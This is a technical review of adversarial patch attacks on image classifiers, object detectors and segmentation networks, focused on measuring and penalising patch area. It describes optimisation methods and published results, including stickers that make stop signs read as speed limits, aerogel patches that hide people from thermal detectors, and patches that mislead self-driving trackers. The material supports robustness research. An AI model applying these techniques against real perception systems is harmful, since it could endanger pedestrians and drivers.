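# Regularising the area of adversarial patches and overlays

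## What an adversarial patch is and how its area is measured

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker places on part of an image so that a computer vision model makes a wrong prediction. The targets are mostly image classifiers and object detectors. A classifier takes a whole picture, assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, and picks the most probable one. A detector returns boxes that mark where objects are, each with a label and a confidence score. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides detectors into one-stage models such as YOLO, which predict boxes and labels in a single pass, and two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them. A detector usually puts several overlapping boxes on one object and then discards all but one. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*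 (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) explains that this makes detectors difficult to attack, because the attack has to disrupt all the boxes at once.

Adversarial patches are a kind of adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes little computation. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then shifts every value by the same tiny amount ε in that direction. Each shift is too small to see, but their effects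 on the output add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the output moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each stays at ε. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines adversarial examples in much the same terms, with the example of a panda that a network mislabels after a change too small for the eye.

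By contrast, a patch leaves most pixels alone and changes the rest by any amount. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced this form of attack, replacing part of the image outright and training a single sticker to work in any scene. In its demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A month later, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) confined the change to about 2% of the image and kept it off the main object. *LaVAN* reports that the earlier patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of conditions, and about 35% when disguised. The difference in size is partly because *LaVAN* was intended to find blind spots in classifiers and did not attempt a physical attack.

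Attacks on detectors soon followed. The early ones listed in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) include DPatch, a 40 by 40 pixel digital patch from 2018, and a 40 by 40 centimetre printed patch from 2019 that hid people from YOLOv2. Recent targets include robot controllers, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports 77% success against one with a patch covering 2% of the image.

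### The composition formula

Most of this work builds the attacked image x' from the original image x in one way:

x' = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here p is the content of the patch, M is the mask (a grid the size of the image, with 1 where the pixel comes from p and 0 where the original pixel stays), and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to define what an attacker may do, and *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) uses it to run an attack. Zhu and colleagues add a texture to the pixels under the mask instead of replacing them. *Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) uses thin black strokes, so p is zero everywhere and the attacker chooses only the mask.

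The attacker can choose the patch's content, position, shape and size. Position alone can matter a great deal. Rao and colleagues let the patch move a few pixels at each step in the direction that most increases the model's error. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches onto test images at every second pixel. One 50×50-pixel patch fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random, but 84% of images had at least one position where it worked. The second figure was bound to be higher because it assumes an attacker who can test all of the thousands of positions. Brown and colleagues allow patches of any shape, and Zhu and colleagues assemble theirs from ten soft-edged rectangles.

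Size differs from the other choices in that more of it never hurts the attacker. Suppose a patch works, and the attacker enlarges the mask. Copying the original pixels into the new part of p leaves x' exactly as it was, so the best attack with the larger mask is at least as good as the best with the smaller one. A search that scores only success therefore has no reason to stay small. (Black strokes are an exception, since extra ink cannot copy what lies beneath it.)

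### Measuring the footprint

The footprint is the number of ones in M divided by the number of pixels in the image. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels on an image of 224 by 224 covers 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, or 4.98%. Halving the side to 25 pixels quarters the area, to 1.25%. The patch in *LaVAN*, 42 pixels square on an image of 299 by 299, covers 1.97%. The percentage is easy to get wrong. Kimhi and colleagues describe a patch of 10 by 10 pixels as covering barely 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.

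Papers often write the count as a norm of the mask. The L0 norm is the number of non-zero entries and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, so the two are equal on a mask of zeros and ones. They differ when an optimiser lets entries take values in between. If 2,500 entries are 0.5 and the rest are 0, the L0 norm is 2,500 and the L1 norm is 1,250. Gradient descent also can't use the L0 norm, because moving an entry from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count unchanged, whereas the L1 norm falls by 0.1. Nara and Matsui therefore define the size of a doodle as the L1 norm of its mask divided by height times width. Some masks, including the one Rao and colleagues use, have a separate entry for each of the three colour channels, so the divisor must be three times as large.

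Other studies divide by the area of the object. Zhu and colleagues report a Mean Area Ratio, the area of the patches divided by the area of the object they attack. If the object fills a 112-by-112-pixel square, a quarter of the image, the 50-pixel patch that covers 5% of the image covers 20% of the object (2,500 of 12,544 pixels). The 20% figure better indicates how much of the object a patch could hide. The ratio is averaged over successful attacks only, which would make a method that failed on the hard images look better than it is, so they compute it at a success rate of at least 95%.

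Studies of person detectors commonly scale the patch with the person. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), the edge of the patch is a constant c times the diagonal of the box around the person. If the box is twice as tall as it is wide, the patch covers 2.5c² of it, or 10% when c is 0.2. This share stays the same at any distance, but the patch's share of the image shrinks as the person moves away. Raising c by half multiplies the patch's area by 2.25. A size in centimetres does not determine either share unless the distance and the camera are also known. MohajerAnsari and colleagues rightly complain that researchers rarely report success as a function of area.

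The footprint also doesn't show how the changed pixels are arranged. "Sparse" can mean that an attack changes few pixels or that it changes few separate regions. Five separate blocks of 3 by 3 pixels are only five regions, but they contain 45 pixels, which *Sparse-PGD* (2024) calls very large for a sparse attack. Conversely, a penalty on individual pixels tends to produce scattered, isolated dots. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) therefore distinguishes sparsity over single colour values, over pixels, and over groups of neighbouring pixels.

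Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *RPATTACK*, measured how limiting the number of connected regions affects their attack. The attack is designed to hide every object from two detectors while changing at most 2% of the pixels. Its score, which has a maximum of 4, is higher when it hides more objects and uses less area. The attack scored 3.57 with no limit on the number of regions and 3.15 with a limit of ten.

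### Goals, access and success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must give one particular wrong label. Zheng and colleagues divide attacks on detectors into hiding attacks, which make an object vanish from the output, and appearing attacks, which make the detector report an object that is not there.

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internals and compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit images and observe the outputs. These terms are not always used this way. Brown and colleagues trained their "blackbox" patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth, which is a test of transfer (success on a model the attack was not optimised against). Many studies mix the two settings. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), for example,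 uses full knowledge of one person detector to build patches that are expected to work on unknown ones.

The attack success rate is the share of tested images on which the attack reaches its goal. Careful studies count only images that the model classifies correctly without the patch, to avoid treating the model's ordinary mistakes as successes. The rate also depends on how the goal is defined. Karmon and colleagues succeeded in 79% of cases when they required the target label with at least 90% confidence, in 91% when the target label only had to rank first, and in 98% when any wrong label would do. Those patches could take pixel values outside the range of a real image. When the researchers kept pixel values within that range and used one patch for many images, the three rates were 28%, 74% and 79%. Some definitions also limit the patch's area. Zhu and colleagues, for example, count a success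 only if the patch fools the detector and stays below a set size.

A high success rate can be brittle. When Karmon and colleagues shifted a patch made for one image by a single pixel, the classifier went back to the original label. The usual remedy is random transformation training, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced as "expectation over transformation". At each step the optimiser draws random transformations such as shifts, rotations, rescalings and changes of brightness, applies them to the attack, and follows the average gradient. For a patch, Brown and colleagues write the goal as

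maximise over p: E[ log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes patch p onto image x at location l after transformation t, and the average E runs over random images, locations and transformations. The method carries over to solid objects: a 3D-printed turtle from Athalye and colleagues came out as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Athalye and colleagues found that robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which they measured as colour difference. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about area. Changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 image, 0.1% of its area, can be enough for an untargeted attack on one known image, while a targeted patch that must work on any image and anywhere in the frame needs a much larger area. The areas of two attacks are therefore comparable only if the attacks had the same task.

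### Why the area needs a limit

A large enough mark hides the object. If black ink covers most of a helicopter, a classifier's failure to label it "helicopter" tells us nothing about how it recognises helicopters. Nara and Matsui shrink their doodles for this reason, because the model's failure has an obvious explanation once a mark changes the meaning of the picture. Targeted attacks have a similar problem, since "toaster" is a fair label for an image that contains a big enough picture of a toaster. Brown and colleagues used a real toaster picture as their control and found it much less effective than the patch. Keeping the mark away from the object also helps. Rao and colleagues keep their patches out of the central 10 by 10 pixels of each image so that the true label stays valid, though this relies on the object being in the middle.

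A large mark is also easy to notice. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) uses at most four patches per image, partly because more would mask most of the content and be conspicuous, even though they would raise the success rate further. Being conspicuous matters less when no person checks the inputs, which Brown and colleagues point out is true of many systems. They add that people who do see a patch may take it for art. Hiding the object remains a concern whether or not anyone is looking.

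Limiting a patch's area makes sense because small patches can still be very effective. Xiang and colleagues made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches covering 3% of the pixels. They attribute this partly to the network's design, in which each local feature draws on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, wider than the usual input image. Even a patch in a corner can therefore affect most of the features, though its effect on each one weakens with distance from the centre of that feature's region.

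Researchers limit the area in three ways. An area penalty adds a term to the attack's loss, so that the optimiser minimises

attack loss + λ × footprint

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much success the attacker will give up for a smaller mark. An area cap forbids anything above a fixed size, such as the 2% of pixels in *RPATTACK*. Growth starts from a small patch and enlarges it only when needed: the attack of MohajerAnsari and colleagues moves up a ladder of sizes whenever progress stalls, and ended with a median footprint of 8.3% against YOLOv5 and 0.9% against Faster R-CNN. The methods also combine, and Huang and colleagues put an area term in their objective alongside the cap.

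## Penalising the mask pixel by pixel

In the most direct form of area penalty, the attacker decides pixel by pixel what to cover and pays the same price λ for each covered pixel:

minimise over M: L(M) + λ‖M‖₀, with every entry of M equal to 0 or 1

Here L is the attack loss, for example a detector's confidence that a person is present, and ‖M‖₀ is the number of covered pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible masks, far too many to try them all. Gradient descent usually handles this many variables by changing each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, but an entry that must be 0 or 1 can't change slightly. Allowing values in between doesn't help by itself, because the count doesn't change until an entry reaches exactly 0, so gradient descent would follow the attack loss as if there were no penalty.

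The usual repair is to let each entry m range from 0 to 1 and to penalise the sum of the entries, ‖M‖₁, in place of their number:

minimise over M: L(M) + λ‖M‖₁, with every entry between 0 and 1

The composition formula still works, but it now blends the patch with the original image. At m = 0.4, a pixel is 40% patch and 60% original. The penalty has slope λ at every value of m, so an entry shrinks unless raising it lowers the attack loss by more than λ per unit. Entries that never meet this threshold go all the way to 0. A squared penalty, λm², would leave many small values because its slope, 2λm, approaches 0 as m does. The sum of the mask entries never exceeds the number of nonzero entries, so the best total loss in the relaxed problem is never higher than in the original one, but the attacker may not be able to use the mask that achieves it.

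### Half-transparent and scattered masks

An entry can come to rest between 0 and 1 if covering a pixel has diminishing returns. Suppose a detector's confidence depends on six pixels in this way:

confidence = 0.90 − 0.12 × (sum of m(2 − m) over the six pixels)

The detector reports the object if its confidence is at least 0.50. Covering a pixel fully lowers the confidence by 0.12. Setting its mask entry to 0.4 lowers the confidence by 0.077, which is 64% of the effect for 40% of the penalty.

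| Mask | Sum | Confidence | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 2.6 | 0.45 | succeeds |
| The same mask rounded at 0.5: 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.66 | fails |
| The same mask with every non-zero entry raised to 1: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 0.30 | succeeds |
| Smallest whole-pixel mask that works: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.42 | succeeds |

Rounding removes the three entries of 0.4, which together supplied about half of the effect. Raising them to 1 instead keeps the attack working but covers one pixel more than necessary. For any λ above 0.024, the fractional mask has a lower total loss than the four-pixel mask. The penalty thus leads the search towards a mask that fails when made from opaque material.

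The sum also ignores how the covered pixels are arranged. A solid block of 50 by 50 pixels has the same sum as 2,500 isolated pixels, but its outline is 200 pixel sides long and theirs total 10,000, so the block is much easier to cut out. Block penalties address scatter by penalising groups of pixels, but an attacker can also keep the per-pixel penalty and add further terms to the loss.

### A loss for infrared patches

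*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) takes this second route to hide people from detectors that use thermal cameras. These cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so printed colours are of little use. The attacker instead attaches a piece of aerogel, an insulating material that makes part of the person look cold. Aerogel has almost the same grey value everywhere in the thermal image, so Wei and colleagues fix the patch content p at that value. The attacker then has to choose only the mask, which determines the patch's shape and position. As with black strokes, a larger patch can work less well than a smaller one.

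The full loss is

L_attack + λ₁(‖M‖₁ + α L_MSE) + λ₂ L_agg

L_attack is the highest confidence among the detector's candidate boxes for the person, so all these boxes disappear once it falls below the detection threshold. ‖M‖₁ is the area penalty. Wei and colleagues say they use it in place of the L0 norm, and they choose the weights λ₁, λ₂ and α from experience.

L_MSE pushes mask values above a chosen threshold towards 1. It is the average over all pixels of (H(m) − 1)², where H(m) equals m above the threshold and 1 below it. The penalty on an entry above the threshold grows with its distance from 1. Entries below the threshold add no penalty, so only the L1 term acts on them, pulling them towards 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the two terms would push the toy mask's 0.8 and 0.6 up and its three entries of 0.4 down. This again rounds the mask, but during the optimisation, while the attack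 loss can still raise other entries to make up for those that vanish.

These terms are hard to balance. The push towards 1 weakens as an entry approaches 1, whereas the L1 term pulls equally hard at every value. The L1 term is also a sum over pixels, while L_MSE is an average. With the formulas as printed, α would have to exceed about 63,000 on a 224 by 224 image for L_MSE to outweigh the L1 term at an entry of 0.6.

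L_agg rewards clustering. It uses the local clustering coefficient, a measure from network analysis. In a network of friends, a person's coefficient is the share of pairs of their friends who also know each other. For a node with k neighbours and e links among those neighbours, it is

C = 2e / (k(k − 1))

In a mask, each pixel has eight neighbours, which form 28 pairs. In 12 of those pairs, the two pixels touch at a side or a corner. To handle fractional masks, Wei and colleagues multiply each neighbour's value by the average value of the neighbours it touches. Their formula then simplifies to

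C = (1/28) × (sum of the products of the two mask values over the 12 touching pairs)

On a mask of zeros and ones, C is 12/28, or 0.43, in the middle of a solid area, 0.21 on a straight edge, 0.11 at a square corner and 0 at an isolated pixel. L_agg is the negative of the average, over the image, of each pixel's C multiplied by its mask value, so more clustering lowers the loss. Enlarging a solid patch also lowers L_agg, because every added pixel contributes to the average. The clustering term therefore counteracts the area penalty as well as discouraging scattered pixels.

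Wei and colleagues found that some entries remained scattered even with all these terms, so they also smooth the gradient. At each step they blur the current mask, rescale the result, and multiply the gradient by it. Entries in a dense part of the mask then change quickly, while entries in empty surroundings hardly change, so a new speck can't easily grow away from the patch. For the same reason, an existing isolated speck should also fade slowly. They end each step by setting the mask to 0 outside the person. The search stops when the confidence and the sum of the mask are both below set limits.

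### What the extra terms cost

Wei and colleagues tested the loss digitally on FLIR ADAS, a collection of thermal images, against a YOLOv3 detector that they had retrained on 7,873 of them. They attacked only test images in which the detector had found the person with high confidence. Adding the terms in steps gave these results:

| Terms in the loss | Attack success rate | Clustering score | Look of the mask |
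|---|---|---|---|
| L_attack | 100% | 0.0057 | like a QR code |
| L_attack, ‖M‖₁ and L_MSE | 99.6% | 0.0427 | grainy dots |
| L_attack, ‖M‖₁, L_MSE and L_agg | 93.6% | 0.4651 | compact patch |

Making the mask sparse and nearly binary reduced success by 0.4 percentage points, and gathering it into a patch reduced it by another 6. That is a modest loss for something a person can cut out. The comparison does not separate the effect of the L1 term from that of L_MSE, because the two were introduced at the same time, and it has no run without gradient smoothing. Under the printed formula for the clustering score, even a completely covered image scores at most 0.43, so the reported 0.4651 must be on some other scale. The scores can still rank the three masks, and the ranking agrees with how the masks look.

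Wei and colleagues also tested the effects of shape and position separately. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with the learned shape in the learned position, 59.7% with the learned shape in random positions, and 54.2% with simple shapes, such as squares and triangles, in the learned position. Simple shapes in random positions never worked. This is good evidence that the patch does more than hide part of the person, at least if the simple shapes were as large as the learned ones, which the paper does not state.

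The attack also lowered the detector's average precision from 100% to 12.05%. Average precision summarises the share of a detector's boxes that are correct and the share of objects it finds, over a range of confidence thresholds. On the same images, an earlier attack with insulated clothing lowered it to 12.30%, and one with small light bulbs to 35.88%.

The paper's main text gives no patch area for any of these results. The nearest figure is a "cover rate" of 0.15, which Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used when they reran the attack in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* with what they describe as the original paper's best settings. They do not define the rate, but it suggests a patch covering about 15% of the person or of the box around them.

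In their rerun, on about 120 pedestrians from a different thermal dataset, the method did much worse. The masks were visibly fragmented despite the clustering term, and success depended heavily on the detection threshold, the confidence above which a detector reports a box. A lower threshold makes hiding harder because the attack has to push the confidence further down. Yong and colleagues report that for infrared attacks based on shape, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 can cut success from over 90% to below 20%. The stopping rule may be part of the reason, since if the search ends as soon as the confidence falls below one threshold, nothing pushes it lower.

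The two papers disagree even more about average precision. None of the attacks that Yong and colleagues compared on YOLOv3 brought it below 91%, compared with 12.05% originally. They point out that earlier papers often left low-confidence boxes out of the calculation, which makes an attack look stronger. If an attack lowers the confidence of every box equally, the boxes stay in the same order and average precision computed over all of them does not change. Yong and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and the datasets differ, so the rerun does not refute the original figures. But a success rate of 93.6% at one threshold is weaker evidence than it first appears.

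The rival attack keeps the L1 penalty, computed as the mask's average value, and needs neither L_MSE nor L_agg. It describes the patch's outline as a closed curve with 13 adjustable coefficients. A formula that counts how many times the curve winds around each pixel gives values close to 1 inside the curve and close to 0 outside. Gradients can pass through this formula to the coefficients, and a single closed curve cannot break up into separate dots. The resulting patches covered 11.7% of the person's box on average.

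### Using the penalty only to find a location

An attacker can also use an L1 penalty to find out where a mark should go, and then settle its shape by other means. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this to design stickers that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They began by allowing a colour change δ anywhere on the sign and minimising

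λ‖δ‖₁ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

where f is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. The L1 norm favours a sparse change, so the change concentrates on the parts of the sign where it has most effect. Eykholt and colleagues looked at a picture of the result and positioned a mask over those parts. They then discarded the first δ and computed a new one inside the mask, with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) in place of L1. The second optimisation averages J over many photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, and adds a penalty on colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

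Half-transparent and scattered pixels do little harm here, because the sparse result is only a map for the person who draws the mask. Its values don't have to be rounded to fully opaque or fully transparent, and that person can connect the scattered pixels by eye.

The norm in this method applies to the colour change rather than the mask, so it measures strength as well as area. Changing 1,000 values by 0.1 adds as much to the L1 norm as changing 100 values by 1. The mask is fixed in the second optimisation, so λ no longer affects the area. For a right-turn sign, Eykholt and colleagues put the mask over the arrow and raised λ, which made the change fainter without reducing its area. They report 73% targeted success for this attack.

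Eykholt and colleagues photographed the stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Stickers in the form of abstract art produced the speed limit label in all 15, while stickers that spelled out words in the style of graffiti did so in 10. They suggest that the lettering did not match the vulnerable regions well. That fits their view that position matters, but they did not report testing the same stickers elsewhere on the sign, so the L1 step's contribution is unknown. *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition* (2020) also criticises the method because the mask requires expert knowledge and manual intervention.

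Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, automate the placement. Their attack uses a patch on the back of a car to make a self-driving system misjudge where that car is. They face the same two problems with the mask, and they deal with fractional values by computing each entry M from an unrestricted number m:

M = ½ tanh(γm) + ½

M always lies between 0 and 1, and a larger γ pushes it closer to 0 or 1. If m is 0.5, M is 0.73 when γ is 1 and 0.99995 when γ is 10. The pixels in a square cell can share one m, which makes the mask coarser.

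To find a compact location, Ma and colleagues slide a window the size of the intended patch across the mask and average the values inside it. To gather the high values into one window, they add a loss term equal to the difference between the highest window average and the mean of all the window averages. Minimising this term as printed would favour a uniform mask, so it can only have the intended effect if its weight is negative. After 20 iterations of this search, they optimise the patch's content at the chosen location. Across four detectors and four tracking algorithms, the complete attack succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests, with patches that covered 12% of the target car on average. The attacker sets the window size beforehand, so the search does not make the patch smaller.

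## Penalising whole groups of pixels

A group penalty discourages scattered pixels by pricing them by the block instead of one at a time. The attacker divides the image into blocks, takes the Euclidean (L2) norm of the change in each block, and adds up the norms:

minimise over δ: L(x + δ) + λ Σ ‖δ_g‖₂, summed over all blocks g

Here δ is the change to the image and δ_g is the part of it inside block g. Statisticians introduced this penalty, the group lasso, to select groups of variables in regression.

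Optimisers often apply such a penalty through a shrinkage step. Suppose a gradient step on the attack loss has produced the values v. The shrinkage step replaces v with the y that minimises

t × penalty(y) + ½‖y − v‖₂²

which is a compromise between lowering the penalty and staying close to v. With an L1 penalty, each value moves towards zero by the threshold t and stops if it gets there. With a group penalty, the whole block shrinks in length by t:

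y = max(0, 1 − t/‖v‖₂) × v

With a threshold of 2, two blocks of two pixels each come out as follows:

| Block before the step | After an L1 step | After a group step |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.10, 0.37) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The L1 step leaves a hole in the first block, but the group step keeps or removes each block as a whole. It multiplies both values in the first block by 0.37, because the block's length is √10, or 3.16, and 1 − 2/3.16 is 0.37. The second block's length is only 1.41, which is below the threshold of 2, so the group step sets the whole block to zero.

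The penalty also grows slowly as the attack fills a block it already uses. In a block of 13 by 13 pixels with three colour channels, changing one of the 507 values by an amount a gives a penalty of a, while changing all of them by a gives a penalty of only √507 × a, or about 22.5a. A group penalty can therefore raise the number of changed pixels while it lowers the number of changed blocks. Like the L1 norm of a colour change, it measures strength as well as extent, so it penalises a faint block less than a strong one.

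### StrAttack and its splitting method

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, brought the group penalty to attacks on image classifiers. Their method, StrAttack, makes faint changes to the existing pixels and does not paste in a visible patch, but it has the same problem of choosing where to act. It minimises

L(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ ‖δ_g‖₂

while keeping every pixel in the valid range and every change below a limit ε. Plain gradient descent handles this badly. The norm of a block has no gradient where the block is zero, which is exactly where the penalty should bring it, so the values would hover near zero without reaching it. The shrinkage formula reaches zero, but it does not cover the other terms and the limits at the same time.

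Xu and colleagues use ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which gives each part of the problem its own copy of the perturbation and gradually forces the copies to agree. In each round:

1. The distortion copy shrinks by a constant factor, the limits copy clips its values to the allowed range, and the group copy undergoes block shrinkage with threshold τ/ρ, where ρ sets how strongly the copies attract each other. A simple formula solves each of these problems exactly, and all three can run in parallel.
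2. A fourth copy, which goes into the network, takes a gradient step on the attack loss while moving towards the other three.
3. Correction terms, the multipliers, add up the remaining disagreements and push the copies together in the next round.

After this search, the attacker can fix the set of changed pixels, drop the group penalty, and re-optimise the changes within it. This removes the shrinkage that the penalty imposed on the remaining blocks.

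The experiments compared StrAttack with the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which minimises the overall size of the change and may alter every pixel. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, both attacks succeeded on all 900 combinations of an image and a random target label. C&W changed 98% of the colour values on average, while StrAttack changed 20%, ranging from 5% for the easiest target labels to 30% for the hardest. However, StrAttack's largest change to any value was bigger, averaging 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for C&W. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, StrAttack changed 16% of the values and C&W changed 96%.

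C&W isn't optimised for sparsity in this comparison, so it is easy to beat on area. A more informative test trimmed the C&W perturbations to the same number of changes as StrAttack's, keeping the largest, and only 6.7% of them still worked. Evidently an attacker has to look for a sparse solution during the optimisation rather than trim a dense one afterwards.

Xu and colleagues also tried overlapping blocks. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average number of changed values from 487 to 562, which they attribute to each shared region belonging to at least two groups.

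### Finding the place and extent of an attack

*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) uses the same penalty to choose which part of a street scene to alter. A segmentation network labels every pixel. The attack is designed to make the network label vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background, such as road, while changing only background pixels. Because it can't cover the objects, it has to exploit the network's use of context.

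The attack divides the background into patches 60 pixels high and 120 wide, each 1.4% of an image of 512 by 1,024 pixels. It minimises the attack loss plus a squared-norm term and a group penalty with a weight of 100. It then keeps the patches with the largest norms, up to a chosen total area, and optimises again inside them without the group penalty. The penalty therefore serves to rank the patches, since the area limit determines how many are kept.

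The tests used 150 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, in which vehicles filled at least 8% of the picture. Success here is the share of targeted pixels that received the wrong label the attacker wanted:

| Network | 25% of background changed | 15% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSANet | 78% | 71% | 64% | 44% |
| PSPNet | 70% | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| DANet | 64% | 43% | 30% | 21% |
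| DRN | 23% | 13% | 9% | 4.5% |
| FCN | 12% | 6% | 4% | 1% |

(The paper defines its sparsity level as the percentage of pixels changed, but success falls as the level rises, so the level must be the percentage left unchanged. The table follows that reading.)

The attack barely affects FCN, an older design that uses little context. On PSANet, which links each location to every other, attacking a twentieth of the background still relabels almost half of the targeted pixels. A related attack that used a different optimiser and could change any background pixel reached 82% on PSANet and 84% on PSPNet. Restricting the attack to a quarter of the background therefore reduced its success only slightly on PSANet and somewhat more on PSPNet. These results do not include randomly placed patches of the same total area, so they do not show how much the group penalty's choice of location contributed.

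### Counting groups instead of adding norms

Penalising a block norm shrinks even the blocks worth keeping. Penalising the number of changed blocks avoids this, because each changed block adds the same penalty however large the change. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) uses this penalty, and its shrinkage step treats each block separately. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the step leaves a block unchanged if half its squared length exceeds the threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 2, the block (3, 1) is unchanged because half its squared length is 5, while (1, 1) becomes (0, 0) because half its squared length is 1.

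GSE, a 2023 attack whose name stands for "group-wise sparse and explainable", also moves away from the sum of norms. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* describes GSE as combining a non-convex penalty with Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent. Non-convex sparsity penalties typically rise steeply near zero and then flatten, so they remove weak changes and hardly shrink strong ones. Nesterov's method uses momentum from earlier steps to speed up gradient descent.

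The same paper introduced ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity) in October 2025. ATOS replaces the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can follow:

Σ (1 − exp(−‖δ_g‖₂² / 2σ²)), summed over all groups g

An unchanged group adds 0 to the sum, and a strongly changed group adds nearly 1. The parameter σ sets how strong a change must be to count. For the groups (3, 1) and (1, 1), the terms are 0.71 and 0.22 when σ is 2, and 1.00 and 0.98 when σ is 0.5. The smaller σ raises the sum from 0.93 to 1.98, close to 2, the number of changed groups.

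A small σ approximates the count well, but it makes the function almost flat for strongly changed groups, which leaves gradient descent little slope to follow. ATOS therefore starts with a large σ, at which the function is convex and has no misleading local minima, and usually halves it every 200 iterations. Weakly changed groups fade early, and the penalty's gradient on the remaining ones shrinks. At the end, rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image turns the smallest remaining changes into exact zeros. If the attack fails, ATOS starts again with more weight on the attack loss. It is guaranteed only to converge to a stationary point, which may not give the smallest possible mask.

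The groups in ATOS are overlapping windows. On CIFAR-10 they measure 4 by 4 pixels and are placed at every pixel, so an isolated changed pixel activates 16 windows. Changing a second pixel activates only 4 more if it is next to the first, but another 16 if it is far away. A solid 4 by 4 square activates 49 windows, while 16 pixels far apart from each other activate 256. The penalty therefore favours compact shapes in any position, whereas non-overlapping blocks would tie the mark to a fixed grid. On ImageNet the windows measure 16 by 16 pixels and are placed every two pixels.

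The comparison with earlier methods includes attacks that aim for any wrong label and attacks that aim for the model's least likely label. Each window of 8 by 8 pixels with at least one change counts as a group. FWnucl, another baseline, applies the nuclear norm to each group, which favours simple patterns within it.

| Model and goal | Method | Success | Pixels changed | Groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
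| CIFAR-10 network, least likely label | FWnucl | 14.4% | 182 | 462 |
| | GSE | 98.7% | 75 | 267 |
| | ATOS | 100% | 52 | 259 |
| ResNet-152 on ImageNet, any wrong label | FWnucl | 65.5% | 17,663 | 19,647 |
| | GSE | 98.4% | 558 | 1,392 |
| | ATOS | 100% | 666 | 998 |
| ResNet-152 on ImageNet, least likely label | FWnucl | 45.3% | 15,944 | 19,215 |
| | GSE | 99.6% | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| | ATOS | 100% | 1,957 | 2,261 |
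| CIFAR-10 network, least likely label, faint changes | StrAttack | 100% | 301 | 602 |
| | Homotopy | 51.0% | 160 | 483 |
| | ATOS | 100% | 172 | 470 |

ATOS clearly improves on StrAttack, and it ran more than a thousand times as fast as the homotopy method on CIFAR-10. Its advantage over GSE is less clear. The paper reports that ATOS changed fewer pixels "in most cases", but it did so in only three of the six comparisons with GSE. When any wrong label counted as success, GSE fooled a vision transformer (ViT) on every image by changing 374 pixels on average, while ATOS needed 860.

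Some of the group counts also look unreliable. For ATOS on that transformer, the paper reports 860 changed groups and 860 changed pixels. Even a solid patch of 29 by 30 pixels away from the image's edge touches 1,332 windows, so the group count is probably a misprint. Other ATOS group counts on ImageNet also look low for the number of pixels changed. The CIFAR-10 group counts are plausible, and they are nearly equal for ATOS and GSE.

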